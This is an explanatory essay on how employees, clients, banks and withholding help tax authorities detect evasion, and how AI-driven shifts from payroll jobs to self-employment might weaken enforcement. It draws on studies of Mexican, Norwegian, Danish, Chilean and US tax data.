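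Before a pension reform in 1997, Mexican workers had little reason to object when employers underreported their wages. More than 80 percent of retirees received the minimum pension, so a low reported wage usually didn't reduce what they got. The reform tied younger workers' pensions more closely to their reported wages, and pension managers had to send them statements three times a year. Between 2000 and 2003, the ratio of median survey pay to median reported pay for men aged 45 or under, relative to that for older men, was 6 to 8 percent lower than in 1997. Estimates based on average pay also show a relative decline but vary more from year to year.

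Kumler and colleagues cannot tell whether workers had been colluding with their employers or did not know what the employers reported, because the reform changed both incentives and information. Workers who did not know could not have been the witnesses the model assumes. Kleven and colleagues raise a similar worry about countries where the tax authority fills in returns automatically, since employees there may never check what their employer reported.

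Norway has such a system, and Bjørneby, Alstadsæter and Telle (2018), in *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees*, found cheating there too. They worked with the tax administration on a trial covering 2,462 firms, such as restaurants, hairdressers and car repair shops, which had to keep a daily register of everyone at work. Inspectors made surprise visits to a randomly chosen group of these firms. The visited firms later reported 18 percent more wages and 22 percent more employees than the rest, and the effect was stronger in small firms. An employee can take part in the evasion just by leaving a pre-filled return uncorrected. The government had picked these trades because it thought evasion was easy in them, so the 18 percent figure is a poor estimate for the whole economy.

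### Replacing the witnesses with AI

Kleven and colleagues wrote before firms could hand much office work to AI, so applying their model to AI is an inference. Suppose the firm of 200 employees replaces 180 of them with AI systems. With e = 0.01, the chance that its secret gets out falls from 87 to 18 percent, and the model predicts that the firm will switch from honest reporting to hiding everything.

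At first, though, the layoffs would make a firm that had cheated more likely to be caught. The 180 former employees know what the firm reported in past years, and Kleven and colleagues point out that laid-off workers have less to lose by talking. Japan makes use of this by letting laid-off workers claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid its contributions, so that their claims expose the employer. The firm's risk would fade as the old returns became too old to reopen.

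A firm with no employees has no one who could report the owner for evading tax. If the tax authority learns of evasion only through insiders, no fine or reward can make a person who works alone report truthfully. A freelance designer is in this position for anything that clients, banks and platforms do not report.

AI could also change how large firms choose to be. In the model, a firm that is too big to cheat can shrink until cheating is safe, but it then loses some productivity. Shrinking is worthwhile only if the small firm's untaxed output per worker is higher than the large firm's output per worker after tax. If workers in small firms produce 60 percent as much as workers in large ones, the highest tax rate the government can enforce is 40 percent. If AI raised that share to 80 percent, the highest enforceable rate would drop to 20 percent. These percentages are invented, but in the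 model, anything that makes small firms more productive relative to large ones makes high taxes harder to enforce. Economic growth has mostly favoured larger firms, and Kleven and colleagues use this to explain why rich countries can tax so much. AI may continue that trend or reverse it, and the growth in US one-person businesses began too early to show which.

Large companies would probably remain easy to tax even after deep cuts in staff. A listed company that went from 10,000 employees to 2,000 would still be above every threshold in the table and would still have shareholders, lenders and outside auditors. The risk in the model applies mainly to small firms run by their owners, and to mid-sized firms that shrink into that group.

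Kleven and colleagues also consider firms that keep no proper books, which is more common among small firms because record-keeping costs them more than it is worth. If AI makes bookkeeping nearly free, more small firms will have accurate records for an inspector to find, which could help the tax authority. But the owner of a one-person firm may be the only person who ever looks at those records, so the tax authority may not learn anything from them.

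### Invoices, clients and banks as witnesses

The model has its own answer to the loss of employees, which is that the authority may not need them if it can see what a firm buys and sells. A firm's sales minus its purchases equal its value added, and the value added all goes to either wages or profit:

sales − purchases = wages + profit

Suppose a firm sells $1,000,000 of services, buys $400,000 of supplies, pays $500,000 in wages and makes a profit of $100,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent on both wages and profit, the total tax is $180,000. If the firm reports only $300,000 in wages, its reported profit rises to $300,000 and the tax is still $180,000. Hiding wages doesn't lower the total tax unless the firm also hides sales or invents purchases. If it hides $200,000 of sales as well, the tax falls to $120,000.

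Large firms in Mexico may have underreported wages partly because they stood to lose little by it. In the early 1990s, 70 percent of Mexican corporations declared no taxable income, so many of them could hide wages without paying more tax on profits. The social security agency and the tax authority did not sign their first agreement to share data until June 2002. Before then, a firm could report low wages to the social security agency and deduct its full staff costs on its tax return, with little risk that anyone would compare the two.

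Business clients help tax authorities check what sellers report, because the two sides have opposing interests. The seller wants to report a low price, while the buyer, who deducts the cost, wants to report a high one. Value-added tax, which every OECD country except the United States charges, uses this conflict by taxing each firm on its sales minus its purchases. The tax is weakest at the final sale, because households deduct nothing. Kleven and colleagues argue that if every business were small and informal, evasion would spread from the final sale back through the supply chain. A shop that hid its sales would not need invoices for its purchases, so its supplier could hide those sales too. A single large firm in the chain stops this, because it keeps full records and wants to deduct its purchases.

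The formula also applies to outsiders, such as a freelancer's clients, if N is the number of people who know about some of the income. Each client knows only their own payment, much as each worker knows only their own pay in the model's second version. If a freelancer with 30 clients hid everything and each client had a 1 percent chance of revealing a payment, the authority would find out only 26 percent of the time, and evasion would be profitable. A rule that makes clients report their payments raises e, the chance that each one reveals a payment, without changing N. If the fine is half the evaded tax, hiding a payment stops being profitable once the chance that the client reports it reaches two in three, even if no one else knows about it. The number of people who know therefore matters much less when the law requires them to report, although how well such rules work in practice is a separate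 question.

Firms that want to borrow must also show lenders convincing accounts, which discourages them from underreporting income. But a freelancer whose main tools are a laptop and an AI subscription may never need a loan.

Tax authorities could learn about a firm's income from its spending on AI. Large companies sell most AI services and keep records of what each customer pays. If a firm spends $5,000 a month on AI systems and declares monthly sales of $3,000, an inspector has a reason to look closer. Inspectors could also use these records to catch firms that claim purchases they never made. Governments would have to require AI companies to report this spending. It would be only a rough guide to sales, because some customers earn far more than others from the same systems.

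Even perfect information about sales would not replace withholding, because the government would still have to collect from each self-employed person, and some would have spent the tax money by the time it was due.

A tax authority that can see a firm's sales can still lose revenue when the law taxes wages and profits at different rates. If the firm in the example paid 15 percent on profits and its workers paid 30 percent on wages, honest reporting would yield $165,000 in tax. Relabelling $200,000 of wages as profit would cut that to $135,000, even though the authority could see all the value added. Bjørneby and colleagues point out that Norwegian firms had a similar incentive in 2014, when the top rate on wages was 47.2 percent and the rate on profits was 27 percent. At those rates, hiding 100 kroner of a top earner's pay saved about 20 kroner even if the firm declared all its sales.

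Workers in an ordinary firm may resist having their wages relabelled as profit, because their pensions and other benefits can depend on their reported wages. The owner of a one-person company receives both the wages and the profit, so no employee objects, and taking part of one's pay as profit is often legal. If AI leads to many more such companies, governments could lose revenue even on income they can observe. Legislators could reduce this loss by bringing the tax rates on wages and profit closer together.

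## How income tax spread as people became employees

If having many employees makes it harder for a firm to cheat on taxes, income tax should have spread as people moved from farms and small shops into jobs with employers. The historical record broadly fits this prediction. It is less clear whether income tax would decline if people left those jobs, because the main studies cover periods when employment was growing.

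### The tax threshold moves down the income scale

Jensen (2019), in *Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System*, assembled household surveys from 100 countries and US data from 1870 to 2010. He sorted each country's workers into ten equal groups by income and calculated the share of employees in each. He counted people as employees only if their jobs leave records that a tax authority could use, so casual labourers and family workers count as self-employed. He also found the income at which a single person without dependants starts to owe income tax.

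In the poorest countries, such as Niger and Malawi, almost nobody except the very top earners is an employee. As countries get richer, employee jobs spread to the middle of the income scale and then to the bottom, and the income tax threshold follows them down. In low-income countries, 1 to 10 percent of workers earn enough to owe income tax, compared with 30 to 50 percent in middle-income countries and 90 to 95 percent in rich ones. The United States went through the same sequence. In 1870, when its income per head was close to India's in 2004, its employees were concentrated in the top tenth of the income scale. In the summary published with his data, Jensen (2021) reports that employees make up 85 to 95 percent of people above the threshold at every stage of development.

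Countries where under 10 percent of workers owe income tax raise 1 to 3 percent of national output from it, while countries where over 90 percent owe it raise 13 to 18 percent. Top tax rates hardly differ between rich and poor countries.

Jensen found little sign that governments set the threshold to protect the poor or exempt farmers. Fewer than 5 percent of the countries tie it to a poverty line or minimum wage, and few exempt farm income entirely. But employee jobs tend to come with schooling, city life and a move out of farming. These three factors explain most of the difference between rich and poor countries in how employee jobs are spread across the income scale, so the surveys alone cannot show that the jobs themselves are what matters.

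Governments also affect how far income tax spreads through where they set the threshold. In an online appendix, Jensen contrasts India, which has kept income tax to about 2 percent of workers by repeatedly raising its threshold, with China, which let incomes overtake its threshold. The share of Chinese workers subject to income tax grew from 0.1 percent to about 20 percent between 1986 and 2008.

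When a government exempts people it cannot easily tax, they owe nothing, so there is no tax gap on their income. The government's weak enforcement appears in the statistics as a low average tax rate. If payrolls shrank and governments responded by exempting more people, part of the revenue lost to weaker enforcement would look like the result of a smaller tax base.

### Factories, courts and state income taxes

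To test whether employment itself changes tax policy, Jensen studied a rise in employment that had nothing to do with tax. It came from industrial development bonds, which American local governments issued in the 1950s and 1960s to build factories in rural areas with many underemployed self-employed people. The governments leased the factories to private firms and repaid the bonds with the rent, so the programme did not itself require higher taxes.

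A long-standing legal doctrine barred local governments from borrowing for private purposes. A state legislature could vote for an exemption, but the bonds remained legally doubtful until the state's highest court upheld the exemption. The wait for a ruling averaged 6.7 years, and in 40 percent of the states it lasted more than ten. Local governments issued few bonds before the ruling and many more right after it. Jensen compared 28 states before and after their rulings, arguing that the timing of the rulings was unrelated to the states' tax plans.

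In the five years after a ruling, the employee share of the workforce rose by 1.7 percentage points, from an average of 77 percent. States also cut their income tax thresholds by about 9 percent relative to average income. Average income and revenue from corporate, sales and property taxes barely changed, so a local boom or a general need for money is an unlikely explanation.

Income tax revenue rose by about 19 percent relative to output in states that did their own enforcement. In states that had agreements to receive the results of IRS audits, employment grew just as much, but revenue showed no clear gain. Jensen argues that checking self-employed people is expensive, so a state working alone extends its income tax once more of the people it would newly tax are employees. The estimates are imprecise because they cover only 28 states. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1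 to 40 percent, and the difference between the two groups of states is only weakly significant.

Jensen used these results to estimate how much of the gap between poor and rich countries comes from employment. In the US states, a 3.6 percent rise in the employee share below the threshold led to a 14 percent rise in the share of workers owing income tax, a ratio of 3.89. Among workers below India's threshold, the employee share is 347 percent higher in the United States than in India:

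predicted increase = 3.89 × 347% ≈ 1,350%
actual increase = 4,500% (from about 2 to 92 percent of workers)
share explained = 1,350 / 4,500 ≈ 30%

The 30 percent estimate is specific to India and the United States; the same method gives 68 percent for Peru and the United States. The method also takes a ratio measured on a very small change and applies it to a very large one. If the effect compounded instead, with each 1 percent rise in the employee share adding 3.89 percent to the share owing tax, the predicted US share would be more than 300 times India's, or over 600 percent of the workforce. The estimate supports the view that employment matters, but not an exact figure for how much. The abstract of the published study (Jensen 2022) omits both the bond programme and the 30 percent.

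### A century of growing taxes

Total taxation followed a similar path. Kleven and colleagues traced it in 14 advanced countries, over a century or more in most of them. Governments typically took less than 10 percent of national output until about a hundred years ago, and the share levelled off at 35 to 50 percent late in the twentieth century. The United States, one of the 14, is now well below that range.

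All the growth in tax as a share of output came from what Kleven and colleagues call modern taxes: income taxes on people and companies, social security contributions and value-added tax. Older taxes, such as customs duties, excises and property taxes, stayed flat or declined. Modern taxes mostly depend on information from someone other than the taxpayer, but not entirely. Income tax also covers the self-employed, who often report their own income, and value-added tax works through invoices between firms, not reports to the authority. The figures therefore show that taxes collected through firms grew, but not how much of that growth came from third-party reporting.

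Kleven and colleagues summarise a different explanation by the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, who argue that governments invest in their capacity to tax when they need it, above all in response to wars. Most of Britain's increase came around the two world wars. But Sweden's level rose smoothly to a similar height even though it was neutral in both, and the many wars before 1900 did not produce large governments. Kleven and colleagues conclude that war mainly affected the timing of the growth.

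### Withholding in wartime

The history of withholding in the United States supports both explanations. *From Contested Concept to Cornerstone of Administrative Practice* (Mehrotra, 2016) describes how Congress first used it for the Civil War income tax, borrowing from a British practice of the early 1800s. Congress repealed that tax in 1872, brought withholding back with the permanent income tax of 1913, and dropped it in 1917 because businesses objected and the government lacked the staff to run it. Congress did so even though the country had entered the First World War that year and needed revenue. At the time, the income tax fell mainly on the wealthy, so collecting it through wages would have raised little.

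By the Second World War, the income tax could reach millions of ordinary employees. Employers had been deducting Social Security contributions from wages since 1937. In 1940 Congress cut the exemption for a single person from $1,000 to $800, which experts expected to help add more than 2 million taxpayers, according to Tax Notes (2022), a tax publication. Further cuts followed, and Tax Notes reports that individual returns rose from 26.3 million in the 1942 filing season to 37 million in 1943. The number of taxpayers grew sevenfold from 1939 to 1945.

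Americans were then paying each year's tax in the following year. The Treasury wanted employers to deduct the tax as people earned. A sudden switch would have made people pay tax on their 1942 income and part of the tax on their 1943 income at the same time (Tax Notes, 2024). Congress solved this by forgiving most of one year's tax, and the Current Tax Payment Act of 1943 made withholding permanent. The Senate Finance Committee (1943) argued in *Current Tax Payment Act of 1943* that collecting tax as people earned would make revenue more certain. It said this would also help people whose income fell because they joined the armed forces or lost their jobs, since they would not owe tax from a year when they had earned more.

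Britain introduced its version, Pay As You Earn, in April 1944. Employers deduct tax from employees' pay using a code from the tax authority and tables based on their total pay so far that year, so most employees have paid the right amount by the end of the year and do not have to file a return.

The war also helped the government win support for withholding. Twight (1995), in *Evolution of Federal Income Tax Withholding*, argues that most Americans opposed it until 1942 and that officials overcame the resistance partly through propaganda. In early 1942, more than 32 million people saw a Disney film in which Donald Duck learned that paying tax was a privilege. Twight, writing in the journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, also thinks withholding makes taxes less noticeable because people never handle the money. If so, a move to self-employment could weaken support for taxes as well as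 their collection, because people who pay their own tax bills would notice the amount more.

American states adopted withholding for their own income taxes at different times between 1948 and 1987, which lets researchers compare collections with and without it. *The effects of introducing withholding and third-party reporting on tax collections* (2021) found that withholding immediately and permanently raised income tax collections by about 29 percent at the same rates. Part of the gain seems to have come from people who had not been filing returns. Total revenue rose by less, because much of the increase was a shift towards income tax and away from other sources, according to an earlier study of the same reforms, Dušek's *Are efficient taxes responsible for big government?* (2006). A state that lost withholding could presumably shift partly back to those other sources.

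### Whether the process can run backwards

In Jensen's model, a government that wants to maximise revenue lowers its income tax threshold when more of the people just below it are employees, and raises it when fewer are. But his evidence comes only from increases in the employee share, and a decline caused by AI might affect different people. Historically, the poorest workers were the last to become employees, whereas the office workers most exposed to AI often earn well. Raising a threshold at the bottom of the income distribution would not exempt them. The government would have to keep taxing them and accept more evasion, or find another way to get information about their income.

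The growth model of Kleven and colleagues suggests that rich countries could absorb some decline in wage employment. In poor countries, taxes are limited by the highest rate the government can enforce, but in rich countries that maximum is above the rate the government wants. If the government wants a rate of 35 percent, it loses nothing when the maximum falls from 60 to 40 percent, but it has to lower taxes if the maximum falls to 30 percent. By this logic, high-tax Denmark would run into trouble before the United States. Real economies probably do not have such a sharp limit, because their small firms already evade some tax.

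Rich countries can collect a lot of tax without American levels of wage employment. According to the OECD, roughly three in ten workers in Greece and one in five in Italy are self-employed, compared with about one in fifteen in the United States. Yet Greece and Italy both collect around 40 percent of national output in tax. They are exceptions to the pattern Kleven and colleagues report across countries, in which tax revenue falls as self-employment rises.

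This is good evidence that more self-employment need not shrink the state, but weaker evidence that such a shift would be harmless. Greece relies heavily on consumption taxes, and Italy on taxes from employees and pensioners, so honest taxpayers may be paying more to make up for those who evade tax. Both countries have also had many decades to adjust to an economy of small businesses, while AI could move people off payrolls much faster.

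Governments now have digital records that their predecessors lacked, which may be the best reason to doubt that a decline in employment would reverse the spread of income tax. Jensen's bond study offers some support, because changes in employment mattered less in states that received audit results from the IRS. Those results seem to have partly replaced information from employers, though the IRS still had to do the audits.

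Records alone may not be enough. In 2012, well into the digital era, Pennsylvania began requiring employers to withhold local income tax from all employees. Bagchi (2025), in *The Effects of Introducing Withholding on Tax Compliance*, found that collections rose by about 9 percent. The same law cut the number of tax collectors to one per county, which may explain part of the gain, but collections rose more where fewer residents had previously been subject to withholding.

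Companies other than employers can also withhold tax. In Costa Rica, credit-card companies deduct tax from businesses' card sales. Brockmeyer and Hernandez found in *Taxation, Information and Withholding* that when the government doubled the rate of deduction, the affected firms paid 32 percent more sales tax, although neither the tax they owed nor the reporting rules had changed. Taking the money earlier made a large difference even though the tax authority already had the information. Extending this to freelancers' income tax would be harder, because card companies know a business's sales but not its costs, and a flat deduction would take too much from people with high expenses.

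Besley and Persson's argument implies that governments would build such systems once they needed the money, but the American record suggests this could be slow. Congress dropped withholding during the First World War and did not restore it until the Second, when most of the new taxpayers had employers who could withhold the tax. If the new taxpayers were freelancers, governments would first have to find other firms to take on the employers' role.

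## Experiments with tax audits and warning letters

The historical studies follow whole economies, where employment, schooling and record-keeping all changed at about the same time. A tax authority can isolate one cause by choosing at random whom to audit or warn, then comparing those people with everyone else. In the best-known experiment of this kind, in Denmark, auditors found that people declared almost all the income that someone else had reported to the tax authority but understated much more of the rest.

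### The Danish audits

For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (2010), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority, SKAT. They drew a random sample of 17,764 self-employed people and 25,020 employees, a category that included pensioners and unemployed people. In 2007 SKAT audited about half of the sample and left the rest unaudited, even when a return looked suspicious. Taxpayers did not know when they filed that they would be audited. The audits covered every item on each return and took 21 percent of SKAT's audit resources for the year.

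Kleven and colleagues weighted their sample to match the population and estimated that Danes had understated their net income by 1.8 percent. Employers, banks and other third parties had reported 95 percent of that income to SKAT, and people understated this part by 0.3 percent. They understated the self-reported part by 37 percent, and that part accounted for 87 percent of the evasion the auditors found.

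The 37 percent figure is easy to misread because it is a share of a small net amount. The average filer declared about 20,100 kroner of self-reported income and 10,000 kroner of self-reported deductions, a net of 10,100 kroner. Auditors found that hidden income and inflated deductions had reduced this net amount by 3,700 kroner, or 37 percent of what was declared. Without deductions, people understated self-reported income by 16 percent. The table gives the rates as shares of what people declared.

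| Type of income | Share reported by third parties | Understatement of the reported part | Understatement of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment income | 11% | 0.9% | 11.6% |
| Dividends and gains on shares | 67% | 0.8% | 14.9% |
| All income before deductions | 92% | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| All income after deductions | 95% | 0.3% | 36.9% |

The 0.3 percent figure is also limited because Kleven and colleagues counted evasion as third-party evasion only if someone declared less than the third party had reported. If a restaurant paid a waiter partly in cash and reported only the rest, the cash counted as self-reported income. The figure therefore shows that people rarely declare less than third parties report, but the reports themselves could be false. More than half of the self-reported evasion was in the category that covers pay, pensions and benefits. The amounts were much larger in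 self-employment, at about 14,000 kroner for each filer with such income, compared with 2,100 kroner for each filer with pay, pensions or benefits.

### Unable or unwilling

Kleven and colleagues conclude that evasion in Denmark is low because people are unable to cheat successfully, and that most are not unwilling. They reach this conclusion by changing one assumption in the standard model of evasion. In the simple version, the chance of being caught, p, is the same however much a person hides. In theirs, it depends on what the person hides. Someone who hides income sensibly starts with the items that nobody else reports, and would have to move on to wages after that. SKAT's computers compare wages with employers' reports, so the chance of being caught jumps at that point. The person stops hiding income when:

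p × (1 + q) × (1 + ε) = 1

The fine rate is q, and ε is the percentage by which p rises when hidden income grows by 1 percent. With the 7 percent chance of detection and 20 percent fine in the Hoover Institution's example, ε would have to be about 11. That is very high for someone with plenty of cash sales to hide, but plausible for someone whose next hidden dollar would come from a salary. The model can therefore explain why people comply even though audits are rare and fines are low.

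Honest mistakes do not explain the pattern well. People confused by the rules would overstate their income about as much as they understated it, but the auditors found 4,255 kroner of understatement per filer and only 511 kroner of overstatement.

A more serious objection is that people willing to cheat may choose self-employment, in which case a laid-off employee who started freelancing might stay honest. The Danish data are partial evidence against this. Self-employed people understated business income that clients had reported by 0.9 percent and the rest by 11.6 percent, so the same group was much less honest about income that clients hadn't reported. Self-reported income from shares, which plenty of employees own, was understated at an even higher rate. Personal traits such as gender, marital status, church membership and home ownership explained only 2 percent of the variation in whose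 returns the auditors corrected, while the amount of self-reported income and SKAT's own warning flags explained 17 percent.

These results don't show how people who have only ever earned wages would treat income that no third party reports. "Unable" is also too strong a word for many people who already have the opportunity to cheat. In the audited half of the sample, about 40 percent had self-employment income. Auditors corrected that income for 14.5 percent of the audited group, or roughly one in three of the self-employed. The rest either declared their income correctly or hid it too well for the auditors to find.

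Audits miss some evasion, and they miss more where there are no records. Older American estimates allowed for this by multiplying what auditors found by 3.28, a figure from a 1976 survey that Kleven and colleagues consider very imprecise. The size of the compliance effect depends heavily on how missed evasion is estimated. If $100 of wages becomes freelance income that no third party reports, still taxed at 30 percent, revenue falls by about $3 at the evasion rate the Danish auditors found, about $8 if that rate is scaled up with the American multiplier, and about $16 if people report only 45 percent of the income, as the IRS's figures suggest.

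Denmark also offers some evidence on how much income is hidden and how much is legally rearranged. The top income tax rate, 62 percent, started at 318,700 kroner. Among self-employed people within 40,000 kroner of that threshold, 19 percent declared an income within 1,500 kroner of it. After the auditors' corrections, 14 percent still had an income in that range. Most of the clustering was therefore legal, or was evasion that the auditors missed. At a similar threshold for income from shares, the corrections barely changed the clustering, and SKAT's inspectors thought that owners of closely held companies were choosing how much dividend to pay themselves. If AI led to many more such companies, better audits would do little to reduce this part of the loss, which is part of the tax-base effect.

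Reporting and withholding usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one makes people declare their income accurately. Kleven and colleagues found that people understated income by 0.2 percent when the payer both reported it and withheld tax, and by 2.1 percent when the payer only reported it. They infer that reporting matters more. This is probably right about what people declare, but the audits did not test whether people paid the tax they had declared, a problem that withholding also solves.

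### After an audit or a threat

The audits also led people to declare more income the next year. Declared income grew by 2,554 kroner more per person in the audited half than in the unaudited half, and 91 percent of the difference was in self-reported income rather than income reported by third parties. For every 100 kroner of extra tax the auditors found, the audited group declared another 55 kroner of tax the following year, without a new audit. The experiment followed people for only one year, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

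In the spring of 2008 SKAT randomly assigned people from both halves of the sample to three equal groups. It sent the first group letters saying it would certainly audit their next return, and the second group letters saying it would audit half of the people in their group. The third group got no letter. SKAT left out the self-employed because including them was too difficult administratively, so the experiment tested the letters only on the people with the least income to hide.

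Even so, the letters led more people to change the return that SKAT had filled in for them. Without a letter, 13.4 percent did so, and a letter raised this by 1.65 percentage points. Almost all the extra changes increased taxable income. The letter saying an audit was certain had about twice the effect of the letter giving even odds of one, which fits the idea that people respond to the probability of an audit and not just to hearing from the tax office.

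Kleven and colleagues also argue that the letters had less effect on people whom SKAT had audited the year before, because they already expected scrutiny. Their figures support this only weakly. Letters raised the share of people correcting their income upwards by 1.54 percentage points among those not audited earlier and by 1.49 points among those who were. The two groups differed mainly in downward corrections, and those estimates are too uncertain to rely on.

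### Letters to Chilean firms

Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, studied 445,734 small and medium-sized Chilean firms that paid value-added tax. In late 2008 and the following spring, the tax authority told about 102,000 randomly chosen firms by letter that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. Other firms got either a letter praising Chile's high tax compliance or a neutral one about the authority's website, and 306,605 got no letter.

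The median firm's declared tax rose by about 12 percent soon after the warning, and after about 15 months it was back to the level of firms that received no letter. The other two letters had no comparable effect. A second round of warnings five months after the first worked at least as well, so the threat did not stop working immediately. But the authority had not increased its audits, and Pomeranz doubts it could keep sending such letters for long without losing credibility.

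The most useful result comes from the 133,156 firms that sold both to other businesses and to consumers. Only the business customers want receipts, because they can deduct what they buy. After the warning, the share of firms declaring higher consumer sales than a year earlier rose by 1.33 percentage points. The share declaring higher sales to businesses rose by 0.12 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

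The warning had more effect on sales to consumers, although an auditor can check a sale to a business much more easily. If firms had been hiding both kinds equally, it should have had more effect on sales to businesses. Pomeranz infers that firms had already been declaring most of their sales to businesses because they knew that an auditor could check them. The inference would fail if firms read the letter as a warning about consumer sales in particular, but she saw no sign of this when she tested the wording on almost 100 owners and employees.

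Most of these receipts were in handwritten books that the authority saw only during an audit. A record held by someone else can therefore discourage evasion even if the tax office does not routinely receive a copy. This evidence suggests that a freelance designer who works for companies is easier to tax than one who works for households.

Smaller firms responded more to the warning, as the model of employees as witnesses predicts. However, small firms also sell more to consumers. When Pomeranz accounted for both size and sales to consumers, the difference between small and large firms shrank by nearly two-thirds in her preferred estimate, and the rest could be due to chance. A firm's type of customer may therefore matter more than its number of employees. The two are hard to separate, and Pomeranz warns against relying on the exact split, but if customers do matter more, a one-person company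 with business clients is less of a risk to revenue than the model suggests.

In a second experiment, Pomeranz studied how enforcement spreads from one firm to another. The authority chose 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that it suspected of evasion and told half of them in advance that it would audit them. Because of an earthquake and administrative delays, it audited only 27 percent of the firms, and it identified 2,829 trading partners from their books. The announcement raised the share of the firms' suppliers declaring more tax than a year earlier by 4.3 percentage points, but it did not change what their clients declared.

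The likely reason is that a firm expecting an audit insists on receipts for its purchases, so its suppliers have to declare the sales. If firms had merely been spreading news of the audits, their clients should have reacted too. Auditing businesses could make the freelancers who supply them more honest through the same mechanism. But these firms had been able to ignore the receipt system until the authority threatened to check it, so the records alone did not make them comply.

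### Other warnings to small businesses

Many tax authorities have tried such messages. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reviews 36 of them in *Improving tax compliance through reminder messages for taxpayers*. Threats tend to have modest effects. Pomeranz estimates an increase of 1.9 percent for the smallest Chilean firms and compares it with an older Minnesota experiment in which letters raised tax by 2.1 percent for middle-income employees and 8 percent for middle-income self-employed people.

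Self-employed people do not always respond more, however. *The 100 Million Nudge* describes an experiment in the Dominican Republic with more than 28,000 self-employed workers and 56,000 firms. Messages about prison sentences or the public naming of evaders increased compliance considerably, mainly because taxpayers claimed fewer exemptions. Firms responded more than the self-employed, and large firms more than small ones, the reverse of the Chilean pattern. Large firms may have had more doubtful exemptions to give up. A message can reduce claims that the authority sees on a return and still do little about unreported sales.

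*Location Matters* (Dong, Satyadini and Sinning, 2025) reports a trial with 12,000 small businesses in Indonesia. It compared sending no letter with sending letters that threatened enforcement, gave information or described public services. Each dollar spent on the threatening letters brought in about $30 over a year. Outside the big cities, letters raised compliance to roughly the level already found among businesses near metropolitan tax offices. Among already compliant businesses near those offices, the letters backfired. Dong and colleagues conclude that authorities should choose where to send letters. Sending warnings to every new freelancer could backfire in the same way.

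### Audits in place of employers

Even if letters have a high return, audits may not be able to replace employers' reports. The Danish audits covered almost 20,000 people and took about a fifth of SKAT's audit resources, so all of those resources would have covered roughly 94,000. Some 360,000 people had self-employment income, given that Denmark had about 5.4 million people, 88 percent of them had to file, and 7.6 percent of filers had such income. Even if SKAT had stopped all its other audits, it could have checked only about a quarter of these self-employed people in a year. Letters work at low cost because most recipients believe that the authority could follow up, which becomes less believable as the number of people to check grows.

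AI may make audits cheaper, but the lack of records to check is a harder problem. Pomeranz notes that auditors usually cannot establish afterwards how many sales a firm made to consumers without issuing receipts. Even an auditor with unlimited time would have the same difficulty with a designer whose household clients paid in cash. Bank records would help when clients paid electronically, if the law let the tax authority see them.

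The trials also changed how some taxpayers were treated while the rest of the tax system stayed the same. In Denmark, third parties still reported 95 percent of income, so auditors could focus on the rest. If a large part of the workforce moved to self-employment, each person's chance of an audit would fall, and honest businesses would face more competitors who paid less tax. People might also come to see evasion as normal. Experiments on a small share of taxpayers cannot measure these effects.

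These trials also didn't move anyone off a payroll. Someone who becomes a freelancer because an employer has replaced them with AI may be more honest, at least at first, than people who chose the work, but may also be poorer and more tempted to evade tax. Kleven and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect for a related reason. They could assign audits at random, but not which income third parties reported. To randomize reporting, SKAT would have had to tell randomly chosen employers to stop reporting wages.

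## What audits find among the self-employed and business owners

Warning letters and random audits show what changes people's behaviour, but the tax a country would lose if income moved off payrolls depends on how much of each type of income people hide. The IRS estimates this from audits of randomly chosen returns. Its misreporting rates for 2014–2016 are 1 percent for income with both third-party reporting and withholding, 6 percent for income with third-party reporting alone, and 55 percent for income with little or no third-party reporting. The 55 percent rate matters most for forecasts about AI and self-employment, but it is the least certain of the three.

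### From audited returns to a national estimate

The IRS audits a random sample of individual returns and weights the results to represent all filers. According to *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), the audits behind the current figures cover tax years 2014 to 2016, but those for 2016 included only returns that claimed certain tax credits.

The IRS then adds income that it thinks the auditors missed. It compares auditors with one another, and if some find much more hidden income than others, it infers that the others are missing some. *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021) gives an example in which one auditor in ten finds all the hidden income and the other nine find 20 percent of it. On average they find 28 percent, so the true amount is about 3.6 times what they find.

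The IRS's adjustment for income that auditors miss makes its final estimates two to four times as large as what the auditors found. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) applied the IRS's method to 2008–2013 and estimated that Americans left 10.7 percent of their true income off their returns. Auditors had found only 3.8 percentage points of this, so the adjustment accounts for nearly two-thirds of the estimate. The method assumes that the best auditors miss nothing, and the estimate is too low if they do. It could also be too high, because the IRS counts the extra income that auditors proposed to tax, and taxpayers sometimes get that amount reduced on appeal.

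Finally, the IRS projects the results forward separately for each line of the tax return. If sole proprietors declare 10 percent more profit, the projected tax gap on those profits also rises by 10 percent. In 2024 the IRS reported that compliance had held steady at about 85 percent, and attributed the growth in the gap since 2014–2016 to a larger economy and changing sources of income, not to changes in behaviour. But its projection assumes unchanged behaviour, so it could hardly have shown a change in misreporting.

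Some of the rates come from even older audits. The projection for large companies uses tax years 2005 to 2011, and the one for employers' payroll taxes uses 2008 to 2010. The IRS has delayed its next update. If AI pushed many people into self-employment, the current method would count the extra income they declared but would not show whether they were more or less honest than earlier freelancers.

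Misreporting on returns filed on time makes up $539 billion of the $696 billion tax gap projected for 2022. *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington group that campaigns for lower deficits, attributes $381 billion of this to individuals' misreporting of income tax. Of that, $179 billion comes from income with little or no reporting, including $117 billion from nonfarm sole proprietors, who own unincorporated businesses by themselves. Wages are by far the largest type of income but contribute very little to the gap. For 2014–2016, the Congressional Research Service (2023) puts understated tax at $7 billion a year on wages and similar income, compared with $126 billion a year on income with little or no reporting.

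### What the 55 percent measures

The 55 percent is a share of profit after costs, and it includes the adjustment for income that auditors missed. Without that adjustment, Guyton and colleagues found that sole proprietors under-reported 37 percent of their income in audits for 2006–2013. The two figures are roughly consistent if auditors find about half of what sole proprietors hide. Suppose a designer earned $137 and declared $63, and an auditor found $37 of the hidden $74. The auditor would conclude that the designer hid 37 percent of their income ($37 of $100), when the true share was 54 percent ($74 of $137). This comparison is approximate, because the figures cover different years and the IRS treats business losses differently.

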